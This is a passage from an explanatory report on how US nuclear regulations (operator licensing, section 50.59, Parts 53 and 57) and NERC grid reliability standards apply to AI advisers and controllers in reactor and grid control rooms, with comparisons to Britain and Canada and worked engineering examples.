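It is unclear how paragraph (i) applies to AI that operates a reactor's controls. Automatic controllers have long moved control rods at some reactors, and software moved one at PUR-1, so the paragraph can't forbid all automatic rod movement. If an AI controller counts as equipment, the law mainly requires a licensed operator to be present while it works. But AI that decides when to raise power is arguably doing the operator's job, and software can't hold an operator's licence. The NRC would have to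 decide when AI counts as equipment and when it counts as an operator. Part 53, a newer set of rules for commercial reactors, explicitly allows an automated control system to take the operator's place in refusing unsafe requests to change power to match demand, according to the eCFR.

### What a licence requires of a person

Part 55 of the same title covers operators' licences. Applicants need a medical examination, a written examination and an operating test, in which they must show that they can read the plant's instruments and respond to faults. Once licensed, they follow a retraining programme with an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. According to the eCFR's *Conditions of licenses*, each licence covers one facility and only the controls it specifies.

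Operators also have to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep a licence active. This keeps them familiar with the plant, but they can meet the requirement by watching an automatic controller, without practising manual control. An operator with an active licence can therefore still lose skill in the way Bainbridge described.

An AI model could probably pass much of the written examination, but a pass would be weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a person. The examination samples only a small part of what an operator needs to know. Examiners have decades of experience of how people who pass go on to perform in control rooms, but they have no such record for AI, which may answer a hard question correctly and then fail at something every trainee can do.

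### The control room and the protection system

The general design criteria, in an appendix to Part 50, set minimum design requirements for reactors. Criterion 19 requires a control room from which people can run the plant safely and keep it safe during an accident, with enough shielding for them to stay there. Criterion 20 requires protection systems that start automatically. The criteria therefore assume that people will be in the control room but don't rely on them for the fastest actions.

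Criterion 24 requires designers to separate the protection system from the control systems. The two may share an instrument, as in the Westinghouse design for steam generators, but only if the protection system would still be reliable enough after that instrument failed.

Suppose the protection system shuts down the reactor when two of three instruments show a low water level. The instrument that also feeds the controller sticks at a high reading, so the controller closes the water valve and the level falls. The two good instruments can still shut down the reactor. But the design also has to withstand one more failure, which would leave only one good instrument when two are needed. Adding a fourth instrument would leave two. An AI controller that drew on dozens of measurements could share many more instruments with the protection system, and engineers would have to repeat this analysis for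 each one.

The rules also require a manual backup for automatic protection. IEEE 603, an engineering standard that the NRC has made binding, calls for control room switches that let operators start the protective actions themselves. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposes adopting a newer edition.

### When a plant may make a change without asking

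Plants change equipment and procedures all the time, and 10 CFR 50.59 determines which changes need the NRC's approval beforehand. The plant's own engineers first check whether a change could adversely affect anything that the plant's safety analysis relies on. If it couldn't, they can go ahead. Otherwise they apply eight criteria, and the plant needs a licence amendment if the change would do any of the following:

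- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, or the consequences of either (four criteria)
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria)
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from a method of analysis described in the safety analysis

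A change to the technical specifications, the operating limits attached to the licence, always needs an amendment. NRC guidance on section 50.59 refers plants to an industry document for digital modifications. For equipment with a known failure rate, industry guidance treats an increase in the likelihood of a malfunction as more than minimal if that likelihood more than doubles. Engineers rarely have such a rate for software, so they often assess its design, testing and operating history qualitatively.

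In November 2026 the NRC proposed revising its guidance to make this route clearer for the most important digital systems. Earlier guidance seemed to bar plants from using section 50.59 to replace a reactor protection system. The NRC now says this was "a mistaken impression", according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). The draft is open for comment until about 20 December. It covers digital equipment in general, but an ML model in a protection system would probably still need prior approval because it could malfunction in ways that the safety analysis did not consider.

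### One AI adviser under these rules

A plant could put the troubleshooting assistant planned for NIVA on a control-room screen and connect it to live measurements, which goes further than its developers have proposed. If the water level in a steam generator started to fall, an operator could ask why, and the assistant might answer that a valve had probably stuck and name the procedure to follow. To install the assistant this way, the plant would have to work through the rules roughly as follows.

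1. The assistant only displays text, and a licensed operator decides whether to move anything, so it complies with paragraph (i) of section 50.54.
2. The plant still needs its full crew. If it wants to run with fewer operators because the assistant saves them work, it has to apply for an exemption.
3. If operators use the assistant on shift, the simulator on which they train and take tests should include it. Part 55 has no specific requirement that they practise catching its errors.
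4. The assistant receives readings from plant instruments, some of which may also serve the protection system. Engineers have to show that a fault in the assistant can't travel back along the connection. A one-way data link is the simplest way to do this.
5. Engineers compare the change with the safety analysis. If operators keep all their alarms and procedures, the assistant is an extra display, and the plant can probably install it without prior approval. If the plant removes an alarm or rewrites an emergency procedure so that operators need the assistant's diagnosis, the engineers have to apply the eight criteria and show again that any credited human action is feasible and reliable.

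The comparison with the safety analysis largely determines how much evidence the plant must produce. If an AI assistant counts as an extra display, the plant could install it in the control room without anyone measuring how often it is wrong. Operators might come to rely on it as heavily as if a procedure required it, while the plant's documents still described it as optional.

Engineers would also have to compare each later update to the model with the safety analysis. That works for a fixed model with occasional new versions, but a model that kept learning in service would change with no separate modification for them to review.

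### Where the guidance implies a human

The Southwest Research Institute looked for problems like these in a study for the NRC, published in October 2024. According to the NRC, the study covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. These guides describe methods the NRC accepts for meeting its rules. For each guide, the institute asked whether a plant can use AI for the work the guide covers, whether the guide is flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide adequately explains how to evaluate the AI, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

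The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides, or roughly one in seven, and sorted them into eight categories.

| Category | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | AI could do a task that the guide gives to an operator or technician |
| Special computations | The guide doesn't adequately explain how to judge a calculation made with AI |
| Testing before operation | AI may need extra tests, including for malfunctions and cyber-security |
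| Habitable control rooms | At a plant that runs itself, the guide may need to focus on protecting equipment |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | AI could take over routine checks that the guide gives to people |
| Software for safety-related uses | The guide suits AI but may need additions |
| Radiation safety support | AI could do work that the guide reserves for certified professionals |
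| Training and human factors | Operators' jobs may change, and it is unclear what they should still practise |

The periodic testing category contains the most guides. In the regulations themselves, the institute found the main potential for conflict in rules that explicitly or implicitly involve human action. Most requirements state only that a task must be completed, without specifying that a person must do it. Most rules on calculations also leave the method open, but the regulations require physics-based models for emergency core cooling and fracture toughness.

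The number of guides is a poor measure of how serious the gaps are, because a single gap in the guidance on operator training could matter more than a dozen in guides to routine inspections. A flexibly worded guide that never mentions AI allows a plant to use it, but gives a reviewer little help in deciding whether the evidence for it is good enough.

### What the NRC has done since

An NRC working group discussed nine options for filling these gaps. Dennis (2025) presented its views at a public workshop that September, in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. The group preferred five of the options: a technical report, a research information letter, interim guidance for reviewers, a desk guide for staff, or one regulatory guide for all uses of AI. It considered it less desirable to revise the existing guides one by one, rely on general AI standards, start a new rulemaking, or make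 no changes.

The group's reasons were the known uses of AI and the maturity of the technology. These are sensible reasons not to write detailed law now, since a rule designed around document assistants could fit an AI controller badly. But none of the five preferred options would bind plants as a regulation does. The group also recommended that each technical area choose its own form of guidance, starting with areas where AI is already likely to appear. This is more piecemeal than the Southwest Research Institute's proposal for general guides on problems that many uses of AI share.

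Dennis acknowledged that waiting has a drawback, because without guidance applicants and reviewers both find it difficult to tell whether an application is complete. He recommended meetings before a formal application and suggested earlier NRC evaluations of machine learning as a starting point.

The NRC does not appear to have issued AI-specific guidance for plants since then. In October 2025 it planned to develop its AI framework further over the next 12 months. At a symposium in March 2026, staff and national laboratories discussed a draft report on a mock safety review, according to the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. The NRC announced its workshop of 15 September 2026 as an information meeting, with progress updates and an opportunity for public feedback on future approaches. In late October the NRC's main AI page, *Artificial Intelligence*,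 listed the workshop among the agency's accomplishments but did not list a new guide for plant owners. Plants are therefore still working under the status quo, one of the options the working group liked least.

### Does the July 2026 overhaul change the operator rules?

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of its reactor rules, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It would amend eight parts of the regulations, but not Part 55. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) covers the 17 provisions the NRC identified as most important, and none concerns operator licensing or crew size. The proposal does amend Part 50, which contains the staffing rules, so a minor edit to them is possible, but a major change would be surprising.

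The proposal could still affect AI through section 50.59. Plants could use the results of a probabilistic risk assessment to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in risk. For an AI adviser that helps with an emergency action, a simple version of the calculation would be

$$\Delta F = f\,b\,(p_{\text{with AI}} - p_{\text{without AI}})$$

where $\Delta F$ is the change in how often the core is damaged, $f$ is how often the emergency happens, $b$ is the chance that the other safeguards fail, and each $p$ is the chance that the operators fail. Suppose the emergency happens once in 100 years and the other safeguards fail once in 100 emergencies. If misleading advice raises the operators' failure rate from 1% to 3%, core damage becomes more frequent by two in a million per year. If nobody has tested operators with the AI and the engineers leave the rate at 1%, the calculated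 increase is zero. The new method would therefore be only as good as the experiments behind the human error probabilities.

Plants could also change some methods of safety analysis without prior approval if they had an approved programme for checking their models. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC would then review the process for establishing that models are credible, rather than each model. This might make it easier to use machine learning in off-line calculations. The proposal would also let applicants justify departures from the general design criteria in a licence application, without a separate exemption.

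None of this is law yet. The comment period closed on 31 August, and NRC chairman Ho Nieh was aiming for the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

### Britain and Canada

British law gives plant owners more choice in how they meet its requirements. The standard conditions that ONR attaches to each nuclear site licence require the owner to use suitably qualified and experienced people for work that could affect safety, and to appoint authorised people to supervise operations. The owner assesses and authorises these people itself, under ONR's oversight, and there is no equivalent of the NRC's operator licence. The owner must also control modifications according to their importance for safety, so an AI adviser would go through a process broadly similar to the one in section 50.59.

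Canada's CNSC certifies key control-room staff, as the NRC does. But while the NRC sets minimum crews in a fixed table, each Canadian plant works out its own by analysing the tasks its staff would have to perform in an emergency, and the CNSC reviews the result. If AI took over some of those tasks, a Canadian plant could use this analysis to argue for a smaller crew, while an American plant would need an exemption.

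Both regulators published a paper of principles with the NRC in 2024, but neither has separate binding rules for nuclear AI. ONR has commissioned more detailed work from Adelard, a British safety consultancy. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) recommends that engineers analyse the whole system, including its people, before focusing on the AI component. Adelard expects that operators will need the skill to recognise when an AI system is malfunctioning. If a model keeps learning in service, engineers would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. An American plant would face the same technical problem. The report is advice to ONR and doesn't bind British plants.

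### Does nuclear AI need its own rules?

The NRC describes its existing framework as "generally sufficient" but says some areas may need clarification or more guidance. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Dennis similarly called the regulations flexible enough to adapt to AI. He added that it is harder to verify whether people can explain and interpret an AI system's output well enough to meet the standards.

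Stephen Saunders, a communications analyst, is a persistent critic of the NRC's approach to AI. In Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, he objects that the NRC calls its rules sufficient while admitting that it has none specifically for AI. He counts four American reactors with AI in live use, including two owned by Constellation that use it for maintenance, fuel planning and monitoring core temperatures. In a 2026 column for Fierce Network, he argues that the NRC made a category error by treating AI as ordinary software, because AI learns, changes and fails differently. He welcomes the NRC's recent research on verifying AI, which he sees as a partial change of mind.

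The usual answer is that AI in a plant is already subject to the rules for whatever job it does. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and General Electric's research laboratory, points out that AI needs a digital platform, which has to meet the requirements for instrumentation and control systems. How strict those requirements are depends on what the system does and how important it is to safety. The report favours filling gaps with guidance rather than new regulations, partly because new regulations could create uncertainty and discourage development. A government agency that funds new energy technology sponsored the report, which may explain the weight it gives to development, but its description of the existing rules is sound.

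It is therefore wrong to call AI in American plants unregulated. Saunders also contrasts the United States with other nuclear countries that he believes have updated their rules, but Britain and Canada are poor examples of this. The argument that existing rules already cover AI is most convincing for protection systems, where the NRC already asks what would happen if the same software failed in every channel. It is much less convincing for an advisory tool that the plant classifies as an extra display, because the requirements depend on the tool's official function, not on how much operators come to trust it.

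Saunders also argues that losing staff would harm the NRC's preferred flexible approach more than it would a detailed rulebook, because flexible rules need expert reviewers to apply them case by case. This argument doesn't depend on whether AI needs its own rules. The Trump administration has proposed cutting the NRC's 2027 budget by about 8% and eliminating nearly 200 positions.

Guidance could fix the main problem with AI advisers without a change in the law, by having plants test operators with wrong advice before installing a tool and periodically check how much the operators have come to rely on it. A plant that wanted AI to replace a licensed operator would need an exemption or a new rule, since section 50.54 requires a person at the controls even if the AI performs better.

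## When may a reactor be licensed without relying on its operators?

The NRC can license a new reactor without relying on its operators if the applicant shows that nobody has to act to limit an accident. Part 53, a set of rules for commercial reactors that took effect on 29 April 2026, covers how to show this. Applicants can choose it over the older rules for a reactor of any type or size. Even a plant that qualifies needs licensed people who monitor it and can shut it down, and qualifying does not prove that AI could safely run it.

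*Part 53* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2026) divides plants into two classes. A self-reliant-mitigation facility needs no human action to limit an accident. Every other plant is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility, whose operators need individual licences much like those required at existing reactors.

### Why some reactors need no help

A reactor still gives off heat after the chain reaction stops, roughly 1% of its full power an hour later. If nothing carries the heat away, the reactor gets hotter until it loses heat to its surroundings as fast as it produces it. In a simple model, its temperature above the surroundings is then

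$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{G}$$

where $P$ is the heating power and $G$ is the heat lost for each degree of difference. Suppose a 10-megawatt reactor still produces 100 kilowatts and loses 0.4 kilowatts per degree. It settles 250 degrees above its surroundings, and if the fuel can withstand that, nobody has to do anything.

A reactor of the same shape and materials with 300 times the power would have only about 45 times the surface area, because surface area grows more slowly than volume. To shed its heat, it would have to get almost 1,700 degrees hotter than its surroundings. Most designers would add pumps or another cooling system, which someone might have to operate. Small reactors can therefore qualify more easily as self-reliant, although Part 53 sets no size limit.

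### The five criteria

Section 53.800 has five criteria, and a self-reliant plant must meet all of them:

1. The plant meets the rule's safety criteria without crediting any human action to limit an accident.
2. The risk assessment also gives acceptable results without such actions.
3. The analysis of the plant's safety functions shows that none of them depends on a credited human action.
4. The plant responds to accidents using only features that credible human errors cannot disable and that nobody has to operate by hand if equipment fails.
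5. The plant needs no important human action for defence in depth, which means having independent layers of protection so that safety never rests on just one.

A plant that needs no help from its operators can still be vulnerable to their mistakes. Suppose a reactor cools itself through a valve that opens when the power fails. If a technician could leave the valve locked shut after maintenance, the plant would not qualify. The designers could fix this with an interlock that prevents the reactor from starting while the valve is locked.

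Because defence in depth is required, a plant is not self-reliant if its second layer of protection is an operator with a pump, even if the applicant calculates that its passive cooling system is sufficient. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry association, complained that the NRC had not clarified defence in depth in a way that gave applicants flexibility.

An interaction-dependent plant also has some freedom to set its crew size by analysing the work instead of following the fixed table for existing reactors.

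### Assigning each safety function

Under section 53.730(d), applicants for both classes must show how the plant will perform each safety function by assigning it to human action, automation, active safety features, passive safety features or the plant's inherent characteristics. For cooling after a shutdown, an applicant might rely on fuel that tolerates high temperatures (inherent), air that flows past the vessel without a fan (passive), or a pump (active) that either automation or a person could start.

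AI would count as automation, which the rule defines as a device or system that partially or fully accomplishes a function or task. This definition covers both trained models and controllers with fixed formulas. A separate document, the concept of operations, must describe the roles of people and automation in normal operation and emergencies. An applicant who promised a "human in the loop" for a reactor like PROMETHEUS would therefore have to say what the human does.

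### The generally licensed operator

At a self-reliant plant, "generally licensed reactor operators" work the controls. The regulation itself licenses anyone whose job may involve working the controls, so nobody has to apply. The licence ends when the person leaves the job. The company reports its operators' names to the NRC every year, and the NRC can suspend an individual's licence.

These operators must understand plant data, evaluate emergencies, start a shutdown, and dispatch and direct operations and maintenance staff. They must also carry out their part of the emergency plan, notify the authorities, and judge whether equipment is fit for service. The company trains and examines them under programmes that the NRC approves beforehand, and it must let the NRC attend examinations. The company also proposes how often to retest them, whereas operators at an interaction-dependent plant take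 a full examination at least every 24 months.

The plant needs enough of these operators to monitor its fuelled reactors continually, with someone always responsible. They must be able to start a shutdown immediately "from their location", which may be far from the reactor, because the NRC's *Part 53* lists remote operation among the rule's features. The shutdown command would then depend on a communications link, so a sensible design would shut the reactor down automatically if the link failed.

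Part 53 also requires displays to show directly whether important relief and safety valves are open or closed, even at a plant whose safety analysis doesn't rely on human action. This requirement addresses the problem with the lamp at Three Mile Island.

People's attention tends to fade when they watch a plant that almost never needs help. The safety case of a self-reliant plant does not depend on the operator, so a lapse would not undermine it. But the operator matters most if the safety case is wrong. Part 53 lets a generally licensed operator approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions in an emergency. The NRC justifies the same power in its microreactor proposal by saying that it cannot predict every scenario. This is an extreme form of Bainbridge's irony, because the operator would have to handle an unforeseen emergency at a plant that may hardly ever have needed help before.

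### Who may refuse a demand for power?

Load following means that a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals, such as a request from the grid. The NRC does not permit it under section 50.54, but Part 53 permits it for both classes of plant. Something must be immediately able to refuse a demand that could challenge safe operation or that the condition of the equipment rules out. Section 53.740(f) accepts any one of the following:

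- an automatic protection system with stricter limits than the ones credited for protecting the reactor
- an automated control system
- a licensed operator

Suppose a reactor at 60% power receives a request from the grid to reach 100% in five minutes. Its power would have to rise by eight percentage points a minute. If the plant's limit is two points a minute, the control system can reject the request without human input. It can also reject the request if a pump is out of service and the plant can safely reach only 80%.

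AI could send the demand, check it, or do both. If an AI scheduler sends demands and a controller checks them against fixed limits, the controller acts as a runtime guard, a simple and separately verified check that blocks commands outside those limits. If the same model does both jobs, one error could lead it to send a dangerous demand and approve it. The load-following paragraph does not explicitly forbid this arrangement, so the NRC would have to catch the problem in its design review. The plant's protection system would still provide a further barrier.

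### Could acting AI run a self-reliant plant?

Part 53's staffing rules do not mention AI. The general licence covers individuals employed in certain jobs, so software could not hold it, and a plant could use AI only as automation. An applicant could argue for this use in two ways.

The easier way is to avoid relying on the AI for safety. Engineers would assume that an AI controller sends the worst possible commands, such as withdrawing every control rod at full speed, and show that the plant still stays within its limits. The AI's error rate would then affect the plant's output and costs but not public safety.

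Protections against human error would support this argument but might not be enough, because a person works a few controls at a time, while software could send commands to dozens of components within a second. The analysis would have to include combinations of commands that no operator could produce, and the AI would have to be unable to disable the protective features.

The harder way is to give the AI a safety function, such as deciding when to open the dampers that let in cooling air. The plant could still satisfy the ban on credited human action, because no human acts. But the applicant would have to show that the AI works when needed. Part 53 drops the older requirement that safety functions survive any single component failure and relies more on risk assessment, which needs an estimate of how often the AI fails. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands,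 engineers would need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure:

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p} = \frac{3}{0.0001} = 30{,}000$$

A simulator could run that many tests, but they would be good evidence only if the simulated accidents resembled real ones.

Data from real reactors could help check the simulations. In October 2026 the NRC amended Part 53 so that applicants can use test data from reactor demonstrations by the Departments of Energy and War. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must identify differences between the demonstration and the commercial plant that could affect safety. A new AI controller would be one such difference if the demonstration had used a conventional controller.

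### Microreactors with nobody on site

The NRC's separate proposal for microreactors, Part 57, would allow remote and autonomous operation. The NRC published it on 1 May 2026 in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*. An executive order required a final version by 23 November, and it was still a proposal in late October.

A reactor would have to meet two limits to use Part 57. In a worst-case accident, a person outside the site could receive no more than 1 rem of radiation, roughly three times what an average American receives from natural sources in a year. The reactor could also contain no more than ten metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium. Plants that can stay within the dose limit without operator action would count as "operator-independent", which is similar to "self-reliant" under Part 53.

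| Requirement | Part 53, interaction-dependent | Part 53, self-reliant | Proposed Part 57, operator-independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's licence | Individual | General | General |
| Crew size | Based on analysis of the work | Enough for continual monitoring | Based on analysis of the work |
| Training programme | NRC approves it | NRC approves it | NRC inspects it but does not approve it |
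| Examinations | NRC approves each one | NRC approves the programme | NRC approves the programme |
| Regular medical examination | Every two years | Not required | Not required |
| Operator can start a shutdown immediately | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The NRC expects some sites to have no staff, since its proposal would require companies that use more highly enriched fuel to check their inventory at least every six months if a facility has no personnel on site. But a licensed operator would still have to be able to start a shutdown, so someone would remain responsible for an unattended reactor.

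According to Power Magazine, Part 57 could allow one licensed operator to oversee a whole fleet of reactors. This may work well if faults are independent, because one person can deal with a fault at one reactor out of 20, but it would work badly if all 20 had received the same faulty AI update. Each reactor would need to stay safe without the operator's attention, and the company would be wise to install updates at a few sites first.

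The NRC calls remote and autonomous operation a "paradigm shift". Its proposal would permit both, but the NRC also asked the public whether to allow them and what additional requirements they would need. The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would also replace full-time resident inspectors with targeted inspections. Fewer company staff and NRC inspectors would therefore be on site to notice a problem.

### Proportionate rules or weaker oversight?

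The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research organisation that supports nuclear power, argues for the change in *Part 57* on the grounds that rules should be proportionate to the harm a reactor can do. University reactors have long had lighter rules than large power plants for this reason. If nobody has to act quickly to protect the public, a crew sized for a large plant adds cost but little safety.

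The institute is more cautious about remote and autonomous operation, which change how people detect, diagnose and correct problems. It wants the NRC to explain what will replace resident inspectors and how a company will keep showing throughout a reactor's life that operator action is unnecessary. It also points out that the NRC left some of these flexibilities out of Part 53, even though a company could apply to license the same microreactor under either set of rules.

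The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, makes the opposing case in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). It argues that governments and companies are using the race to build AI, and AI's demand for electricity, to justify faster licensing and weaker nuclear regulation. President Trump has put pressure on the NRC. Executive Order 14300, which he signed in May 2025, requires the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to make a final decision on each new reactor application within 18 months. He dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, the following month. Another order extended White House review of new rules to independent agencies, including the NRC.

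The basic approach of Part 53 predates this pressure. A 2019 law required the NRC to write new rules for advanced reactors, and the agency discussed staffing and operator licensing under Part 53 at public meetings in 2022. It published the proposed rule in October 2024, before Trump returned to office (NRC, 2026). But it did finish the rule more than a year before the legal deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The criticism applies better to Part 57, which the NRC wrote to carry out the order. Part 57 would drop the NRC's approval of operator training programmes for operator-independent plants, although its limits on dose and fuel reduce the harm that a poorly trained operator could cause.

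Political pressure matters more for how well the NRC applies these rules than for the idea behind them. Operators at an existing reactor have a chance on every shift to notice designers' mistakes, but at a self-reliant plant much of that responsibility moves to the reviewers who decide before it opens that it needs no human help. They would have to do this within the order's deadline, at an agency that may lose nearly 200 positions. Part 53 requires the company to ensure that the plant continues to meet the five criteria, but if the reviewers accepted a flawed analysis at the start, the company could keep the plant as approved and never discover the error.

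## What do grid rules require of system operators?

North American grid rules place most duties on companies rather than on their control room staff. A company must keep its part of the grid within limits and staff its control room with certified people, but the rules rarely specify whether a person or a computer must choose an action. AI that advises operators therefore fits the rules fairly easily, but AI that takes actions itself is harder to fit, because several rules are written as if a person gives the orders and none limits how often an AI system may be wrong.

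### The duty to act

In NERC's standards, a "transmission operator" is the company that runs high-voltage lines and employs the system operators. A reliability coordinator is an organisation that monitors a wider area and can give these companies orders.

NERC's standard TOP-001-6, *Transmission Operations*, requires each transmission operator to act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by instructing others. Generating companies and local distributors must follow those instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. IRO-001-4 gives reliability coordinators a similar duty, and transmission operators must follow their instructions. A company can therefore breach the rules by failing to act, even if acting would have had serious consequences, such as disconnecting customers.

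TOP-001-6 also requires companies to let their system operators approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and control equipment. For example, an engineer needs the operators' approval to take an alarm system down for an update. The same would presumably apply to an AI tool that the company uses to monitor the grid.

### Certificates and training

The NERC standard PER-003-2 requires companies to staff their real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate, earned by passing an exam. NERC's glossary defines a system operator as "an individual", so software could not qualify. Unlike an NRC licence, the certificate isn't tied to one site, so it shows general competence but not knowledge of a particular network.

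PER-005-2 covers local knowledge by requiring each company to list the reliability tasks its operators perform, train them on those tasks, and verify that they can do each one. If the company adds or changes a task, it has six months to verify that its operators can do it. If an AI adviser changes how operators respond to overloads, they might use it for months before anyone has to check that they can do so competently. Under the standard, the company also decides whether the adviser has changed the task.

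### Data, alarms, speech and software

TOP-010-1(i) requires companies to have a procedure for judging the quality of real-time data and showing that quality to system operators. They need a similar procedure for the analysis in their real-time assessments. If AI performed part of an assessment, the company would have to decide how to recognise a poor result and show it on the screen. The standard also requires a separate monitor that notifies operators when the alarm software fails, a warning FirstEnergy's operators lacked in 2003.

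COM-002-4 covers spoken instructions. A system operator might telephone a substation and say, "Open breaker 412." The person there repeats the instruction, and the system operator confirms or corrects it. This catches misheard words but not bad decisions, because the two people can accurately repeat and confirm an instruction to open the wrong breaker.

CIP-010-4 is a security standard for software changes. It requires the company to record a baseline for each important computer system, including the operating system, other software, open network ports and security patches. The company must authorise any change from the baseline and verify that the security controls still work. For the most important systems, it must also test the change beforehand. These checks cover security, so a new AI model could pass them all even if it gave worse advice than the old one.

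Canadian provinces adopt NERC's standards and publish the versions they enforce. The New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards* lists PER-003-2 and PER-005-2, and the Nova Scotia Energy and Regulatory Boards Tribunal's *Mandatory Standards Subject to Enforcement* (2025) lists COM-002-4. In Ontario, CIP-010-4 took effect in October 2022 and TOP-001-6 in April 2024, according to the IESO's *Standards Roadmap Milestone July 2026* (2026).

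In March 2026, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved CIP-010-5, the successor to CIP-010-4, and ten other revised security standards. The revisions make it easier to use virtual machines, which are software versions of computers that can share physical computers and move between them. Companies will have to comply in 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026), but can adopt the standards earlier.

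The new standards let companies manage changes without relying only on a fixed baseline, which could suit AI software that changes often. They also contain an exception that lets a company choose an equally effective alternative if a system can't meet a requirement. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings. FERC worried that companies would grant themselves this exception without oversight, so it ordered NERC to write criteria and make companies report each use. A closed AI product that can't produce the required security logs might qualify for the exception.

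### Automatic action that the rules already allow

Much of the grid runs without anyone approving each action. Automatic generation control works from a number called the area control error, which in simplified form is

$$\text{ACE} = (N_{\text{actual}} - N_{\text{scheduled}}) - 10B\,(F_{\text{actual}} - F_{\text{scheduled}})$$

Here $N$ is the net power flowing out of the area in megawatts, $F$ is the frequency in hertz, and $B$ is a negative number that sets the area's share of correcting the frequency. Suppose an area exports 30 megawatts less than scheduled, the frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60, and $B$ is −50. The error is −40, which a system operator can check with a calculator, so the area's generators have to produce 40 megawatts more.

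Protective relays act even faster, but each one mostly protects its own line or machine, while a remedial action scheme protects a wider part of the grid. Suppose a power station has two lines that can each carry 800 megawatts. If it sent out 1,200 megawatts and one line failed, the other would overload, so without a scheme the station could never send out more than 800. A scheme lets it send out 1,200 by disconnecting 400 megawatts of generation as soon as a line fails.

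Remedial action schemes are a good precedent for AI that acts on the grid because they change the grid before a person agrees. PRC-012-2 makes up for that by requiring a review first. The scheme's owner sends the design to the reliability coordinator, which normally has four months to examine it. The reviewers consider, among other things, whether the failure of one component could stop the scheme from working and what would happen if it operated at the wrong time. The owner can't put the scheme into service until it has resolved the problems they find and obtained their approval.

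Planners then re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years, because the grid around it changes. The owner tests most schemes at least every six years and has 120 days to analyse any operation or failure to operate. System operators must monitor whether the schemes are working but don't have to approve their actions.

### One switching decision, step by step

Suppose two lines supply a city. Line A carries 700 megawatts and line B carries 500, and B can carry up to 850 in an emergency. If A failed, 60% of its flow would move to B. The flow on B would then be

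$$F_B' = F_B + d\,F_A = 500 + 0.6 \times 700 = 920$$

where $d$ is the share that moves. Nothing is overloaded yet, but a single failure would put B 70 megawatts over its limit.

An AI adviser recommends switching at a substation so that lines A and B no longer connect to the same busbar. A would then carry 650 megawatts and B would carry 420. If A were lost, 55 percent of its flow would shift to B, bringing B to about 778 megawatts, which is within its limit. The system operator must then check whether the recommendation is right.

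| Step | Who | With what | In what time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the possible overload | The transmission operator | Contingency analysis | At least every 30 minutes |
| Check the measurements | The system operator | Data-quality warnings and nearby readings | No set time |
| Test the recommendation | The system operator or a support engineer | Power-flow study and contingency analysis | No set time |
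| Start fixing the problem | The transmission operator | Its operating plan | As the plan specifies |
| Switch | The system operator | Remote control, or a call to the substation | As the plan specifies |
| Assess the new arrangement | The transmission operator | Contingency analysis | Within 30 minutes of the last assessment |
| Report what was done | The transmission operator | A call or message to the reliability coordinator | As the coordinator's method specifies |

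The measurements come first because a wrongly reported breaker position could mislead both the AI adviser and the software that checks its advice. Some errors are easy to find. If the screen shows a line as disconnected but a meter shows 200 megawatts flowing through it, one must be wrong.

The power-flow study is the most important check. NERC (2017) describes power flow as an application for studying different grid configurations and calculating their voltages and flows. The operator enters the proposed switching and simulates the loss of every important line, transformer and generator, not just line A. Switching changes how power divides throughout the area, so the new arrangement might protect B but leave a third line exposed to the loss of a transformer. An AI adviser that looked only for ways to relieve B could miss this risk.

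No standard specifically requires this study before the switching. TOP-001-6 requires an assessment every 30 minutes, so an operator who switches one minute after an assessment might not have to do another for 29 minutes. Many companies run contingency analysis every few minutes, which shortens that gap, but it is safer to run the study first.

TOP-001-6 requires the transmission operator to start its operating plan when an assessment finds that the grid is beyond a limit. The reliability coordinator's method determines whether a possible overload counts as exceeding a limit. If the AI adviser suggests an arrangement that the plan doesn't include, the operator needs some basis for using it, such as a clause that allows other actions after a study. When breaching a limit could cause failures across a wide area, the transmission operator must get back within it in a set time, which is never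 more than 30 minutes.

If the switching goes wrong, the transmission operator answers to NERC and FERC for any breach of the standards. Penalties can exceed a million dollars a day for each violation. The company that sold the AI adviser does not answer to them under the standards unless NERC has registered it for some other role, so its responsibility depends mostly on its contract. The transmission operator therefore has a strong reason to test the adviser, even though the standards set no test for it.

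### If the AI did the switching itself

Some of the rules would apply much as before if the AI system sent the command to the breakers without waiting for the system operator.

| Rule | Does it fit acting AI? |
|---|---|
| Keep the grid within limits (TOP-001-6) | Yes, because the company has this duty whether a person or software acts |
| Assess the grid every 30 minutes (TOP-001-6) | Yes |
| Show operators the quality of data and analysis (TOP-010-1(i)) | Yes for the assessment, but not clearly for the AI's choice of action |
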